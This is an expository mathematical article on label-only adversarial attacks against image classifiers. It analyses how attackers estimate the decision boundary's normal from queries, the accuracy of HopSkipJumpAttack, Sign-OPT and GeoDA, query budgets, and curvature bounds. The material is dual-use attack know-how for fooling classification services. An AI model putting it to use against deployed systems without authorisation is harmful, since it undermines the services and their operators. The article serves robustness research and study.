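# Gradient estimation in adversarial attacks on classifiers, and how the shape of the decision boundary limits it

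## Decision boundaries, gradients and what an attacker can observe

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier return a different label. Most of the research concerns images, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the model can use calculus to compute a good direction for the change, but one who can only send images to a remote service and read the returned labels has to estimate that direction. The shape of the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes, limits how good the estimate can be.

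### The difference function

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Image networks commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

An adversarial example is an input x + r that the classifier labels differently from x, although r is small. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the smallest such r as the shortest vector that moves x into a region with another label. Length here means Euclidean length, which gives the simplest geometry, though other measures exist, such as the largest change to any single value.

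*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduces the attacker's goal to the sign of a difference function S. In a targeted attack, S is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, S is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the original class's score. Suppose an image of a cat scores 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The untargeted S is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and S for an attack targeting fox is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The attack succeeds wherever S is positive, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where S is zero. For inputs with d dimensions, the equation S = 0 removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions.

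The gradient ∇S is the vector of S's d partial derivatives, one per input coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. At a boundary point it is also perpendicular to the boundary. This is because S stays at zero as a point z(t) moves along the boundary, so its rate of change, which is ∇S · z′(t) by the chain rule, is zero. The gradient therefore has a zero inner product with every direction tangent to the boundary. These directions span d − 1 dimensions, so ∇S must lie along the one remaining direction, the normal.

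This requires S to be differentiable with a nonzero gradient, and Chen and colleagues assume both. Real networks can break the first assumption because S has a kink wherever two rival classes tie. A network built from rectified linear units (which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero) is also piecewise linear, with kinks throughout the input space. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a smooth function still approximates such a network at a scale somewhat coarser than the linear pieces.

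The normal matters to an attacker because the shortest path from an input x to the decision boundary runs along it. If z is the boundary point nearest to x, the line from x to z is perpendicular to the boundary at z, because otherwise moving z slightly along the boundary could bring it closer to x.

### Three levels of access

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute ∇S directly. With score-based access, the attacker submits inputs and sees the confidence scores, which are enough to evaluate S but not to differentiate it. With label-only access (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the top label, which amounts to the sign of S. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and relies on it to fool the target too. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) counts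 transfer attacks as black-box attacks, alongside score-based and label-only attacks, which query the target. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses the same division.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) ranks label-only access as the most limited black-box setting and therefore the most practical. "Practical" here must mean that the attack assumes the least about the target, since label-only attacks need more queries than attacks in the other black-box settings.

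A white-box attacker gets all d components of the gradient from a single backward pass through the network. A score-based attacker can obtain one component by evaluating S, nudging one coordinate and evaluating S again. Getting the whole gradient this crude way takes d + 1 = 150,529 queries. At a boundary point, the same nudge gives a label-only attacker just the sign of that component, which is one bit. Doubling S everywhere doubles ∇S but leaves every label unchanged, so even unlimited labels can reveal only the gradient's direction, not its length.

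Chen and colleagues give three reasons why queries are scarce. Services limit the rate of queries, charge for each one, and can filter out a burst of near-identical images as fraud. When the paper appeared, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the 150,529 queries above take about 84 minutes to estimate one gradient at one point, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still says that approximating the normal typically takes a substantial number of queries. Zheng and colleagues found that inputs far from the boundary take more queries across the methods they tested.

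Many label-only attacks therefore use random probes instead of measuring coordinates one by one. They send B probes, each at a small random displacement of length δ from a boundary point, multiply each displacement by the sign (+1 or −1) given by the returned label, and average the results.

### Alignment and the cost of a wrong direction

Since labels reveal only direction, the natural yardstick for an estimate is an angle. The alignment of an estimate ĝ is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient:

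c = (ĝ · ∇S) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖∇S‖)

An alignment of 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. A negative value means that the estimate points away from the boundary.

On a flat boundary the cosine converts directly into distance. Let the nearest crossing lie at distance D from x. If S is linear, its value at x is −D‖∇S‖, because a walk of length D straight along the gradient raises it to zero. Now walk a distance t in some other direction, with cosine c to the normal. S rises by tc‖∇S‖, so

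S = ‖∇S‖ (tc − D),

and this reaches zero at t = D/c. If c is zero or negative, the walk never crosses.

| Cosine to the normal | Angle | Distance to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | D |
| 0.9 | 26° | 1.1 D |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2 D |
| 0.1 | 84° | 10 D |
| 0.02 | 89° | 50 D |

Under this rule, an attacker whose direction is 60 degrees off the best one, a cosine of 0.5, needs a perturbation only twice the minimum size, so a better estimate at that point could at most halve it. At a cosine of 0.02, the attacker needs fifty times the minimum, and a perturbation that large is usually no longer faint.

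### Why a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything

In high dimensions, a cosine of 0.02 is far better than a random guess. The squared cosines between a uniformly random unit vector and d mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras. By symmetry, each has an average of 1/d. Any fixed direction, such as the normal, can be one of the axes, so the root-mean-square cosine between it and the random vector is exactly 1/√d. For the 224 by 224 image, √d is 388 and the typical cosine is about 0.0026, an angle within 0.15 degrees of a right angle.

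*Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) uses a shortcut to approximate the full distribution of the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one. A vector of d independent standard normal numbers has length close to √d, and its inner product with any fixed unit vector is also a standard normal number, so the cosine is approximately a standard normal number divided by √d. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact density of the angle θ between two random directions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2) and concentrates around 90 degrees as d grows. With d = 150,528, only about three random directions in a thousand are more than 0.44 degrees from perpendicular to a fixed direction.

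If the normal to the decision boundary is taken as north, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies in a thin slab around the equator, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes. When d = 150,528, the textbook's bound puts less than one part in 10¹¹ of the ball further than 0.02 of its radius from the equatorial plane. By the Gaussian approximation, a random guess has a cosine of 0.02 or better with the normal about four times in 10¹⁵. An estimate that good contains real information about the boundary, even though an attacker who follows it must still travel fifty times the minimum distance to cross.

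For a typical random direction, c is about 1/√d, so by the D/c rule the direction crosses a flat boundary at a distance of about √d times D, here 388 D. The cube of possible images, with every value between 0 and 1, also has a diagonal of length √d. So if the nearest crossing is one unit away, the crossing in a typical random direction is about as far away as an all-black image is from an all-white one, and most walks will leave the cube before reaching the boundary.

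D is small in practice. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, attacked an ordinarily trained network of an older design on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs. Perturbations of length 0.25 reduced its accuracy from 95% to 2%. For these images √d is about 55, so if the boundary were flat, an image whose nearest crossing is 0.25 away would need a random perturbation of length about 14 to cross it.

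Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d law for flat boundaries, up to constants and with high probability. They count a crossing in either direction along the random line, so the result also covers negative cosines. Their constants are loose for a single line, and no proof could make them tight, because the distance to the crossing, as a multiple of D, varies so much between lines. Half of all random lines have a cosine smaller in magnitude than 0.67/√d, which puts their crossings beyond 575 D for the 224 by 224 image. About a tenth of all lines cross beyond 3,000 D.

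### Curvature, and two kinds of eigenvalue

All of this assumes a flat boundary. Bending is a matter of second derivatives. The Hessian H of S is the d by d table of them: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. Near a boundary point z, a small displacement v changes S by approximately

S(z + v) ≈ ∇S · v + ½ vᵀHv.

Multiplying by H changes the direction of most vectors, but an eigenvector v only changes length or flips, so Hv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. For a Hessian, λ is the rate at which the slope along v changes with movement along v.

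A two-dimensional example shows how the gradient and Hessian determine the boundary's curvature. If S = 2x₂ + 3x₁² + x₂², the boundary S = 0 passes through the origin. The gradient there is (0, 2), so the normal points along x₂ and the tangent along x₁. The Hessian is diagonal, with eigenvalues 6 (along x₁) and 2 (along x₂). Only the 6 describes how the boundary bends, because only x₁ is a tangent direction. Dividing it by the gradient's length, 2, gives a curvature of 3. Solving S = 0 near the origin confirms this, since it gives the parabola x₂ ≈ −1.5x₁². The circle that best fits this parabola at the origin has radius 1/3, and the curvature of a plane curve is one over that radius. Dividing by the gradient's length is necessary because doubling S doubles both the Hessian and the gradient but doesn't change the boundary.

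The sign of the curvature also matters. In the example, the original input sits just below the origin, where S is negative, and the boundary bends down around it. This positive curvature brings sideways crossings closer than D/c. Where the curvature is negative, the boundary bends away from the input, and the crossings are further away or disappear.

In d dimensions, the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point. Paiton and colleagues tested their method of computing them on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r, and got the right answer to within rounding error. They report that an older formula by Poole and colleagues, which projects the Hessian onto the tangent directions and divides by the gradient's length, fails the same test. It seems to fail because an extra zero, along the normal direction, is counted as a curvature. In all nine cases the reported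 average error is 1/(rd), exactly what d − 1 correct values and one extra zero would give. Once the normal direction is left out, the method in the two-dimensional example works.

Random directions require a very flat boundary. Over a distance of √d times D, a boundary of curvature κ bends by roughly κ(√d D)²/2 = κdD²/2, which is small compared with D only if κD is far below 2/d. Fawzi and colleagues prove a theorem for curved boundaries that scales the same way. It covers a single random direction only if the boundary's smallest radius of curvature is at least 5d times D, or about 750,000 D for the 224 by 224 image. They nonetheless found their estimates accurate on the image networks of 2016. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest this is because most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, so there is hardly any curvature along a random direction.

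"Eigenvalue structure" can mean two things here. The curvature spectrum is the set of principal curvatures at one boundary point, and it describes how the surface bends there. The gradient covariance spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of gradient directions across many inputs, and it describes how much those inputs share vulnerable directions. In two dimensions, the covariance eigenvalues are 1 and 0 if half the gradient directions point one way along an axis and half point the opposite way, and both are ½ if the directions are spread evenly around the circle.

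The spectrum of the boundary's curvature and the spectrum of its normals do not determine each other. For example, a boundary made of flat facets has zero curvature at almost every point, but its normals can vary arbitrarily. The two spectra do seem to be linked in trained networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the boundary curves strongly in a few directions near each input, that different inputs tend to share these directions, and that the normals across inputs span only a low-dimensional subspace.

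## Estimating the normal of a flat boundary from labels

A flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, so a label-only attacker has one direction to find. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of probes and the dimension of the input. Real boundaries curve, which adds error, but most of the difficulty is already present in the flat case.

### Finding a boundary point

Far from the boundary, small displacements don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. HopSkipJumpAttack (Chen and colleagues) therefore starts by finding a point z on the boundary. For this, it needs an image x′ that already has a label the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, it blends the original image x with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it uses an image from the target class.

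The straight line from x to x′ must cross the boundary. A query at the midpoint shows which half contains a crossing, and each further query halves the interval again. Chen and colleagues stop when the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its original length. For a 224 by 224 colour image, with d = 150,528, that is one part in 58 million, which takes 26 queries. They keep the end of the interval where the attack succeeds, so z lies just past the boundary.

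### Averaging signed probes

The attacker then sends the B probes z + δu₁, …, z + δu_B, where each u is a random unit vector. If φ is the sign (+1 or −1) that each label gives, the average of the signed displacements is

ĝ = (1/B) (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B).

To see why the average points along the normal, suppose the normal points north. A probe to the north-east lands where S is positive, so it gets +1 and enters the average unchanged. A probe to the south-west gets −1, which flips it to north-east. After the flips, every displacement has a northward part, while the eastward and westward parts are equally likely and cancel over many probes.

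A probe direction u can be written as u = βν + w, where ν is the unit normal to the boundary, β is the component of u along ν, and w is tangent to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and passes through z, the label gives the sign of β exactly. Multiplying u by this sign gives the signed probe, |β|ν ± w. A random direction is as likely to contain −w as w, so the tangent part averages to zero and the mean of the signed probe is ν times the average of |β|.

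In high dimensions, that average is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0021 for the 224 by 224 image, whereas the tangent part of each probe has length almost exactly 1. The estimator relies on the small northward parts adding up while the large tangent parts partly cancel.

The method is older than attacks on neural networks. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer recount in *SurFree* (2020) that researchers in digital watermarking had worked on the same problem since 1997. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier that reports whether an image contains a hidden mark. An attacker who can query the detector but not see inside it wants to remove the mark while changing the image as little as possible. Watermarking researchers already used bisection to reach the boundary, estimated the gradient at a boundary point and restricted the attack to fewer dimensions. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJumpAttack very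 similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006. The last watermarking paper they cite on the subject, from 2007, used random directions without estimating a gradient, as did Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack on neural networks.

### The accuracy of B probes

The calculation is easiest when the probe directions are perpendicular to one another. An attacker can arrange this by drawing random vectors and subtracting from each its overlap with the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, the sum of B perpendicular signed unit vectors has length √B. Its component along the normal is the sum of the B values of |β|, which is about B√(2/(πd)). Dividing the second by the first gives the expected cosine between the estimate and the normal:

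E[cos] = c √(B/d), with c ≈ √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved this formula for the HopSkipJumpAttack estimator but only bounded c between 2/π and 1. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, gave the exact constant for a closely related estimator. It is c = √d Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This constant is 1 in one dimension, 0.90 in two, and practically equal to √(2/π) for any image of realistic size.

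For a 224 by 224 image and 100 probes, the batch size with which HopSkipJumpAttack starts, Li and colleagues get a cosine of only about 0.02 between the estimated and true normals. That is eight times the typical cosine of a random guess, but the estimated direction still meets the boundary about fifty times further away than the nearest boundary point.

A lucky batch is unlikely to help, because the cosine varies little between batches. Ma and colleagues also derive the mean of the squared cosine, (1 + (2/π)(B − 1))/d. Together with the mean cosine, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.0016 in the example, so nearly every batch of 100 has a cosine between 0.017 and 0.024.

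In practice, attackers often draw their probes independently and leave the small overlaps in place. The northward part of the average is still about √(2/(πd)). The tangent parts are now B independent random vectors of length close to 1, and their average has length of about 1/√B. The ratio of the second to the first is the tangent of the angle between the estimate and the normal, so

cos ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

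When B is much smaller than d, this agrees with the formula for perpendicular probes, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The two separate only when B becomes comparable with d. For the 224 by 224 image they give:

| Probes B | Cosine, independent probes | Cosine, perpendicular probes | Angle, independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 89° |
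| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 86° |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 78° |
| 79,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 60° |
| 150,528 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 51° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | – | 26° |

While B is small, doubling the cosine takes four times as many probes. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 79,000 independent probes (πd/6) or 59,000 perpendicular ones. Even a full set of d perpendicular probes leaves an angle of 37 degrees between the estimate and the true normal, because the attacker learns the sign of each component of the normal but not the component's size.

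If the probes are perpendicular and the attacker knows nothing else about the normal, no other calculation from the same labels gives a better estimate than the sign average. The labels give the sign of each of the B measured components but not its size. By symmetry, the best guess therefore gives all B components the same size, and that guess is the sign average.

Choosing each probe based on earlier answers might improve the estimate, but a counting argument limits the gain. B yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^B different final estimates. The directions whose cosine with a given estimate is at least t form a cap that covers less than (1 − t²)^(d/2) of all directions, for t up to about 0.7. For 2^B such caps to cover most of the possible normals, t² can be at most about 1 − 4^(−B/d). With 100 queries, this limits the cosine to 0.030, compared with 0.021 for the sign average. A cosine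 of 0.5 would need at least 31,000 queries. So without prior knowledge of the normal's direction, no label-only method can cut the number of queries the sign average needs on a flat boundary by much more than half.

### The average estimate and a single estimate

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that can look much more encouraging. The cosine between the expected value of their estimate and the true gradient tends to 1 as the probe radius δ shrinks, and on a flat boundary it is exactly 1 for any radius. They describe the estimator as asymptotically unbiased.

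The theorem concerns the average over infinitely many batches and holds for any number of probes B per batch, including one. A single signed probe has an average cosine of 0.0021 with the normal of the 224 by 224 boundary, which is no better than a random direction with the correct sign. But the average of infinitely many such probes points exactly along the normal.

An attacker has one batch at a time, so the relevant quantity is the average cosine of a single-batch estimate, c√(B/d), not the cosine of the average estimate. The two are easy to confuse when a paper reports a "cosine" and an "expectation" together. Chen and colleagues treat the scatter of single-batch estimates separately, as variance, and increase the batch size as the attack proceeds. Using more probes reduces this scatter but does not change any bias. A smaller radius reduces the bias from curvature, but does not by itself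 reduce the scatter.

### When the point is slightly off the boundary

Both formulas assume that z is exactly on the boundary, but bisection leaves z a small distance h past the boundary. A probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d along the normal. If h is several times larger than that, almost every probe returns +1, and the estimate is little more than an average of random vectors.

The loss depends on the ratio a = h√d/δ. For a flat boundary and B much smaller than d, the offset multiplies the cosine by e^(−a²/2). At a = 1, 84% of the labels are +1 and the cosine is 61% of its ideal value. At a = 2, 98% of the labels are +1 and the cosine falls to 14% of its ideal value.

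Chen and colleagues reduce this loss in two ways. They set δ to 1/d times the current distance from the original image. This choice and their stopping rule for the bisection together keep a at or below 1. They also subtract the batch's average label from every label before forming the sum. If 84 of 100 labels are +1, the average is 0.68, so each +1 counts as 0.32 and each −1 as −1.68. This gives more weight to the rare labels, which carry more information. By the same calculation, subtracting the average raises the cosine from 61% to 83% of the ideal at a = 1, and from 14% to 45% at a = 2.

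Their experiment on a 20-layer network trained on the small CIFAR-10 images agrees with this. They compared estimates with the true gradient for radii from a hundredth to a hundred times their recommended value. The recommended radius gave the highest average cosine between the two, and subtracting the average label helped most when the radius was badly chosen.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same sign average with Gaussian probes in their attack *GeoDA* (2020). They choose the radius from the labels, aiming for roughly equal numbers on the two sides of the boundary. In a test with 1,000 queries at one boundary point, very small probes all landed on the adversarial side because the point was not exactly on the boundary. Very large probes also all landed on that side, because they damaged the image badly enough to change its label. A flat boundary through z would have split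 the large probes evenly, so the flat model no longer applies at that radius.

### What confidence scores would add

With confidence scores, an attacker can measure the gradient's component along any probe direction u, not only along a single coordinate:

(S(z + δu) − S(z))/δ ≈ ∇S · u

Early score-based attacks measured one pixel value at a time, while later ones used random directions and weighted each by the change it produced.

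If an attacker knows the gradient's exact components along B perpendicular directions, the best estimate is the gradient's projection onto the subspace those directions span, as Ma and colleagues note in setting out the theory of score-based attacks. For random directions, the squared cosine between this projection and the gradient averages B/d, so the typical cosine is √(B/d). The sign average achieves 0.80 of this, so an attacker with only labels needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many probes as one with scores to reach the same accuracy. The same factor applies to independent Gaussian probes, for which the weighted average has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + d/B).

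This is a surprisingly small advantage. In the attacks that Maho and colleagues surveyed in 2020, score-based methods had cut the number of queries per image from hundreds of thousands to fewer than a thousand, while label-only methods had cut it from about a million to tens of thousands and, in one case, a few thousand. A factor of 1.57 cannot explain a gap of about ten. The gap probably exists partly because scores are informative everywhere, so a score-based attacker can estimate a gradient at the original image and follow it from there, without repeatedly returning to the boundary. Scores also let an attacker use prior knowledge, because they show how much a promising direction helps.

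Scores give a larger advantage when the attacker can make enough probes to estimate the full gradient. With d perpendicular probes and a locally linear S, the score-based attacker's estimate has a cosine of 1 with the true gradient, while the label-only attacker's estimate has a cosine of 0.80.

### OPT and Sign-OPT: the distance along a ray

A label-only attacker can also obtain real-valued measurements by using extra queries. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) estimate the gradient of G(θ), the distance from the original image x to the first point along direction θ where the attack succeeds. The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but G usually changes smoothly with θ, and bisection along θ can measure it to any desired accuracy. The smallest perturbation lies in the direction that minimizes G.

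On a flat boundary, G(θ) = D/c, where D is the distance to the nearest crossing and c is here the cosine between θ and the normal. For a θ of length 1, differentiating gives

∇G = −(D/c²)(ν − cθ).

The vector in brackets is the component of the normal that is perpendicular to the ray. Stepping against the gradient of G therefore turns the ray towards the normal, and the gradient is zero when the two point in the same direction.

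The attack, known as OPT, estimates this gradient with the random gradient-free method. It picks a Gaussian vector u, measures G at θ and at θ + εu with ε = 0.005, divides the difference by ε, and multiplies u by the result. Cheng, Le and colleagues found a single estimate very noisy, so they averaged 20. For a flat boundary and a 224 by 224 image, the formula for real-valued measurements gives this average a cosine of about 0.012 with the true gradient. Their convergence theorem requires G to have a Lipschitz gradient, and it bounds the number of steps needed to shrink that gradient to size τ by a multiple of d/τ².

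Measuring G takes many queries because the bisection has to be fine enough to resolve the small difference between two nearby rays. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at tens of queries for each value of G, but observes that a single query is enough to find the sign of the difference. After measuring G(θ) once, the attacker turns the ray to θ + εu and queries the point at the old distance G(θ). The boundary is closer along the new ray if the attack succeeds at that point, and further away if it fails. Sign-OPT multiplies each u by the resulting sign and averages the results. In the paper's experiments, it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than OPT.

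The flat-boundary formulas account for a saving of this kind. A value of G contributes only as much to the estimate as 1.57 signs, so if a value takes k queries and a sign takes one, signs give the better estimate for the same number of queries whenever k exceeds 1.57. If a bisection takes ten queries, for example, 200 queries yield either 20 values, for a cosine of 0.012, or 200 signs, for a cosine of 0.029.

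Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack use nearly the same estimator. Sign-OPT turns the ray slightly at a fixed distance, which moves the queried point away from z, perpendicular to the ray, and the label shows which side of the boundary the point is on. Its queries therefore probe d − 1 of the d dimensions. Cheng, Singh and colleagues argue that HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate may have a larger variance because it uses one point, while their estimate compares two. This difference disappears on a flat boundary because S is zero at z, which gives HopSkipJumpAttack a reference value too. Any advantage Sign-OPT showed late in their comparison more likely comes from how the two attacks use their estimates.

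Sign-OPT provably converges, but the guarantee is weak for images. The bound on the gradient of G is of order √(d/T) + d/√B, where T is the number of steps. More steps shrink only the first term, and the second is small only if B is well above d², which is over 20 billion for the 224 by 224 image.

They also tried to get a better estimate from the labels with a support vector machine, which looks for the shortest vector on the correct side of every probe by a fixed margin. It performed about as well as plain averaging. This is expected for a flat boundary, because when the probes are perpendicular and of equal length, the shortest such vector is the sum of the signed probes, which points in the same direction as the sign average.

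Ma and colleagues write that the sign trick significantly reduces accuracy. With random probes, it lowers the cosine by about a fifth for the same number of directions, according to their formulas. The loss becomes serious when one direction is much better than the rest. Suppose a substitute model supplies a direction with a cosine of 0.5, and the attacker adds 99 random ones. With exact values, the good direction would get nearly all the weight and the cosine would stay at 0.5. Signs weight all 100 equally, which lowers the cosine to 0.068 by the formula Ma and colleagues derive for this case. Their remedy, Prior-OPT, uses a few more queries to weight each supplied direction by its quality.

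### GeoDA's bound and its query schedule

The cosine formulas describe the typical accuracy of an estimate. Rahmati and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds with a chosen probability for any finite number of probes. They draw each probe from a Gaussian distribution and flip those that fail to change the label, which leaves a Gaussian cut in half by the boundary. In units where each coordinate has variance 1, its mean is a vector m of length √(2/π) along the normal. If m̂ is the average of the B flipped probes and R is their covariance matrix, then with probability at least 1 − p

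‖m̂ − m‖ ≤ √(tr R / B) + √(2 λ_max ln(1/p) / B).

Here tr R, the sum of the variances, is just under d, and λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of R, is 1. For the 224 by 224 image with 100 probes, the first term alone is 39, while the vector being estimated has length 0.8. An error that large could leave the estimate pointing in any direction. With p = 0.05, the bound begins to constrain the direction at about 240,000 probes and guarantees a cosine of 0.5 at about 320,000, four times the number needed. The bound is this loose because it allows the error to point in any direction, including directly opposite the normal, whereas nearly all of the real error is tangent to the boundary.

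The bound also applies to the average before the attacker scales it to length 1. The appendix to *GeoDA* applies it to the unit normal with the same constant, although dividing by a length of 0.8 increases the error. The division does not change how the error depends on B, which Rahmati and colleagues use to plan the attack.

GeoDA estimates the normal at a boundary point, searches from the original image in that direction for a new boundary point, and repeats. Rahmati and colleagues assume that each round multiplies the remaining excess distance by a factor λ below 1, and that the estimation error in a round with N probes adds a term proportional to 1/√N. Later rounds shrink the errors from earlier ones, so early errors matter less. For a fixed total number of queries, the total error is therefore smallest when the number of probes grows geometrically, by a factor of λ^(−2/3) each round.

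*GeoDA* uses λ = 0.6 and a first batch of 70 queries, so each batch is about 1.4 times the last. A budget of 20,000 queries then covers 14 rounds, with nearly 5,900 queries in the final round. By the flat-boundary formula, the cosine rises from 0.017 in the first round to 0.16 in the last. HopSkipJumpAttack's batches grow more slowly, as 100√t in round t. In the *GeoDA* comparison it took 42 rounds to spend the same budget, which puts its last batch at about 650 queries and the cosine at 0.05. The two final cosines do not directly measure which attack does better, because HopSkipJumpAttack adds each step to its existing displacement and so retains something from earlier estimates, while GeoDA starts again from the original image in every round.

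Part of the argument for the schedule is loose, because the proof derives the error in distance from the length of the estimated vector, although this error depends on the vector's angle. The conclusion still holds for B well below d, since the distance to a flat boundary along the estimate is D√(1 + πd/(2B)), which also falls roughly as 1/√B. Rahmati and colleagues tuned λ by trying several values on ten images, and the formula their appendix derives for λ on a spherical boundary never exceeds 0.09.

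On a perfectly flat boundary, λ would be zero because the normal is the same at every boundary point, and it would be best to use the whole budget on one estimate. Rahmati and colleagues tried this on a standard image network, and it did worse than the other two schedules they compared, equal batches and growing batches. They attribute this to the boundary's curvature, which no number of probes at a single point can correct.

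## The error that curvature adds, and the Lipschitz bounds on it

On a curved boundary, some probes return a different label than they would if the boundary were flat. This happens less often with shorter probes, because a smooth surface is closer to flat at a smaller scale. Chen et al. and Li et al. both proved bounds on the resulting error, under the same assumption about how fast the gradient of S can change.

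### The Lipschitz-gradient assumption

The assumption is that some constant L satisfies

‖∇S(x) − ∇S(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all x and y near the boundary point z. If L is 10, for example, a step of length 0.01 changes the gradient by a vector no longer than 0.1. Where S has second derivatives, the assumption amounts to requiring that every eigenvalue of the Hessian H lies between −L and L. If L is zero, S is locally linear.

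The assumption limits how far S can stray from its linear approximation. Since S is zero at z, Taylor's theorem gives the value at a probe as

S(z + δu) = δ ∇S · u + ½ δ² uᵀHu,

with H taken at some point between z and the probe. The second term is at most Lδ²/2 in size. The linear term is δ‖∇S‖β, where β is again the component of u along the normal. The linear term therefore decides the label whenever |β| is larger than

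w = Lδ / (2‖∇S‖).

Doubling S doubles both L and ‖∇S‖, so only their ratio matters. Let r = ‖∇S‖/L, which is a length. No principal curvature at z can exceed 1/r in absolute value, so r is the smallest radius of curvature that the assumption allows there. Then w = δ/(2r).

In the earlier example, S = 2x₂ + 3x₁² + x₂², the Hessian's eigenvalues are 6 and 2 and the gradient at the origin has length 2, so L = 6 and r = 1/3. For probes of length 0.1, w is 0.15. A probe with β = −0.1 lands at x₂ = −0.01, below the tangent line, where a flat boundary would give the label −1. But the actual boundary curves below the probe, so S is about +0.01 and the label is +1. A probe with β = −0.2 is outside the doubtful range. Its S is about −0.01, so its label is −1, as it would be with a flat boundary.

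### Two caps and a band

Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues concerns the expected estimate, the average over infinitely many batches. Their proof divides the sphere of probe directions into three parts. Every label is +1 in the cap around the north pole, where β > w, and −1 in the cap around the south pole, where β < −w. In the band around the equator, between the caps, each label could be either +1 or −1.

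The caps cause no error in direction. For each β in a cap, all tangent directions are equally likely and get the same label, so the tangent parts cancel as they do on a flat boundary. The error comes from the band, and the size of the error depends on the share p of directions that fall there. In high dimensions most directions lie near the equator, so even a narrow band can hold many of them. At most, p is about w√(2d/π).

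The next step compares the expected estimate with its value on a flat boundary, which is a vector along the normal of length about √(2/(πd)), the average of |β|. Probe directions have length 1, so Chen and colleagues can bound the total effect of the band by 3p. Dividing 3p by √(2/(πd)) gives a relative error of at most 3wd. A small relative error e lowers the cosine by about e²/2, so

cos(E[ĝ], ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²) = 1 − (9/8)(δd/r)².

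The proof itself gives (d − 1)², which the theorem rounds up to d².

The last step of the proof is not quite rigorous. A relative error e can lower the cosine to √(1 − e²), which is slightly less than 1 − e²/2. The theorem is still true, because the error is much smaller than 3p.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, improved the constant from 9/8 to 1/2, as a special case of bounds for general projection maps. They treat the normal and tangent parts of the error separately. A probe in the band has a normal component of at most w, so a wrong label there adds little error along the normal. The tangent error is at most p, compared with 3p in the older proof. When δ is small compared with r, their full formula lowers the constant further to 1/8, which is 9/8 divided by 3².

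The constant makes little practical difference. For a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528), the bound reaches zero at δ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ r with a constant of 9/8, at 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ r with 1/2, and at 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ r with 1/8. At the smallest of these radii, only about one probe in a thousand falls in the band, so 99.9% of the labels are certain to match those of a flat boundary. The bound still guarantees nothing there, so it must be very loose.

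### A bound on a single estimate

Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues uses the same caps and band but bounds the average cosine of a single batch. They take B perpendicular probes, so the sum of the signed probes has length √B whatever the labels. The average cosine is then √B times the average of βφ for one probe, where φ is its label.

In the best case, φ matches the sign of β everywhere, which gives the flat-boundary value c√(B/d), with c about 0.80. In the worst case, φ is wrong throughout the band. Integrating over the known distribution of β gives

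(2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1) · c√(B/d) ≤ E[cos] ≤ c√(B/d).

The power (1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) is the fraction of the average |β| that comes from the caps. The band contributes the rest, which in the worst case is subtracted from the caps' contribution, so the bound reaches zero when the two are equal. For the 224 by 224 image this happens at w = 0.0030, or δ = 6.1 × 10⁻³ r, where about 76% of the probes fall in the band. This δ is nearly a thousand times the one at which Theorem 2's bound reaches zero.

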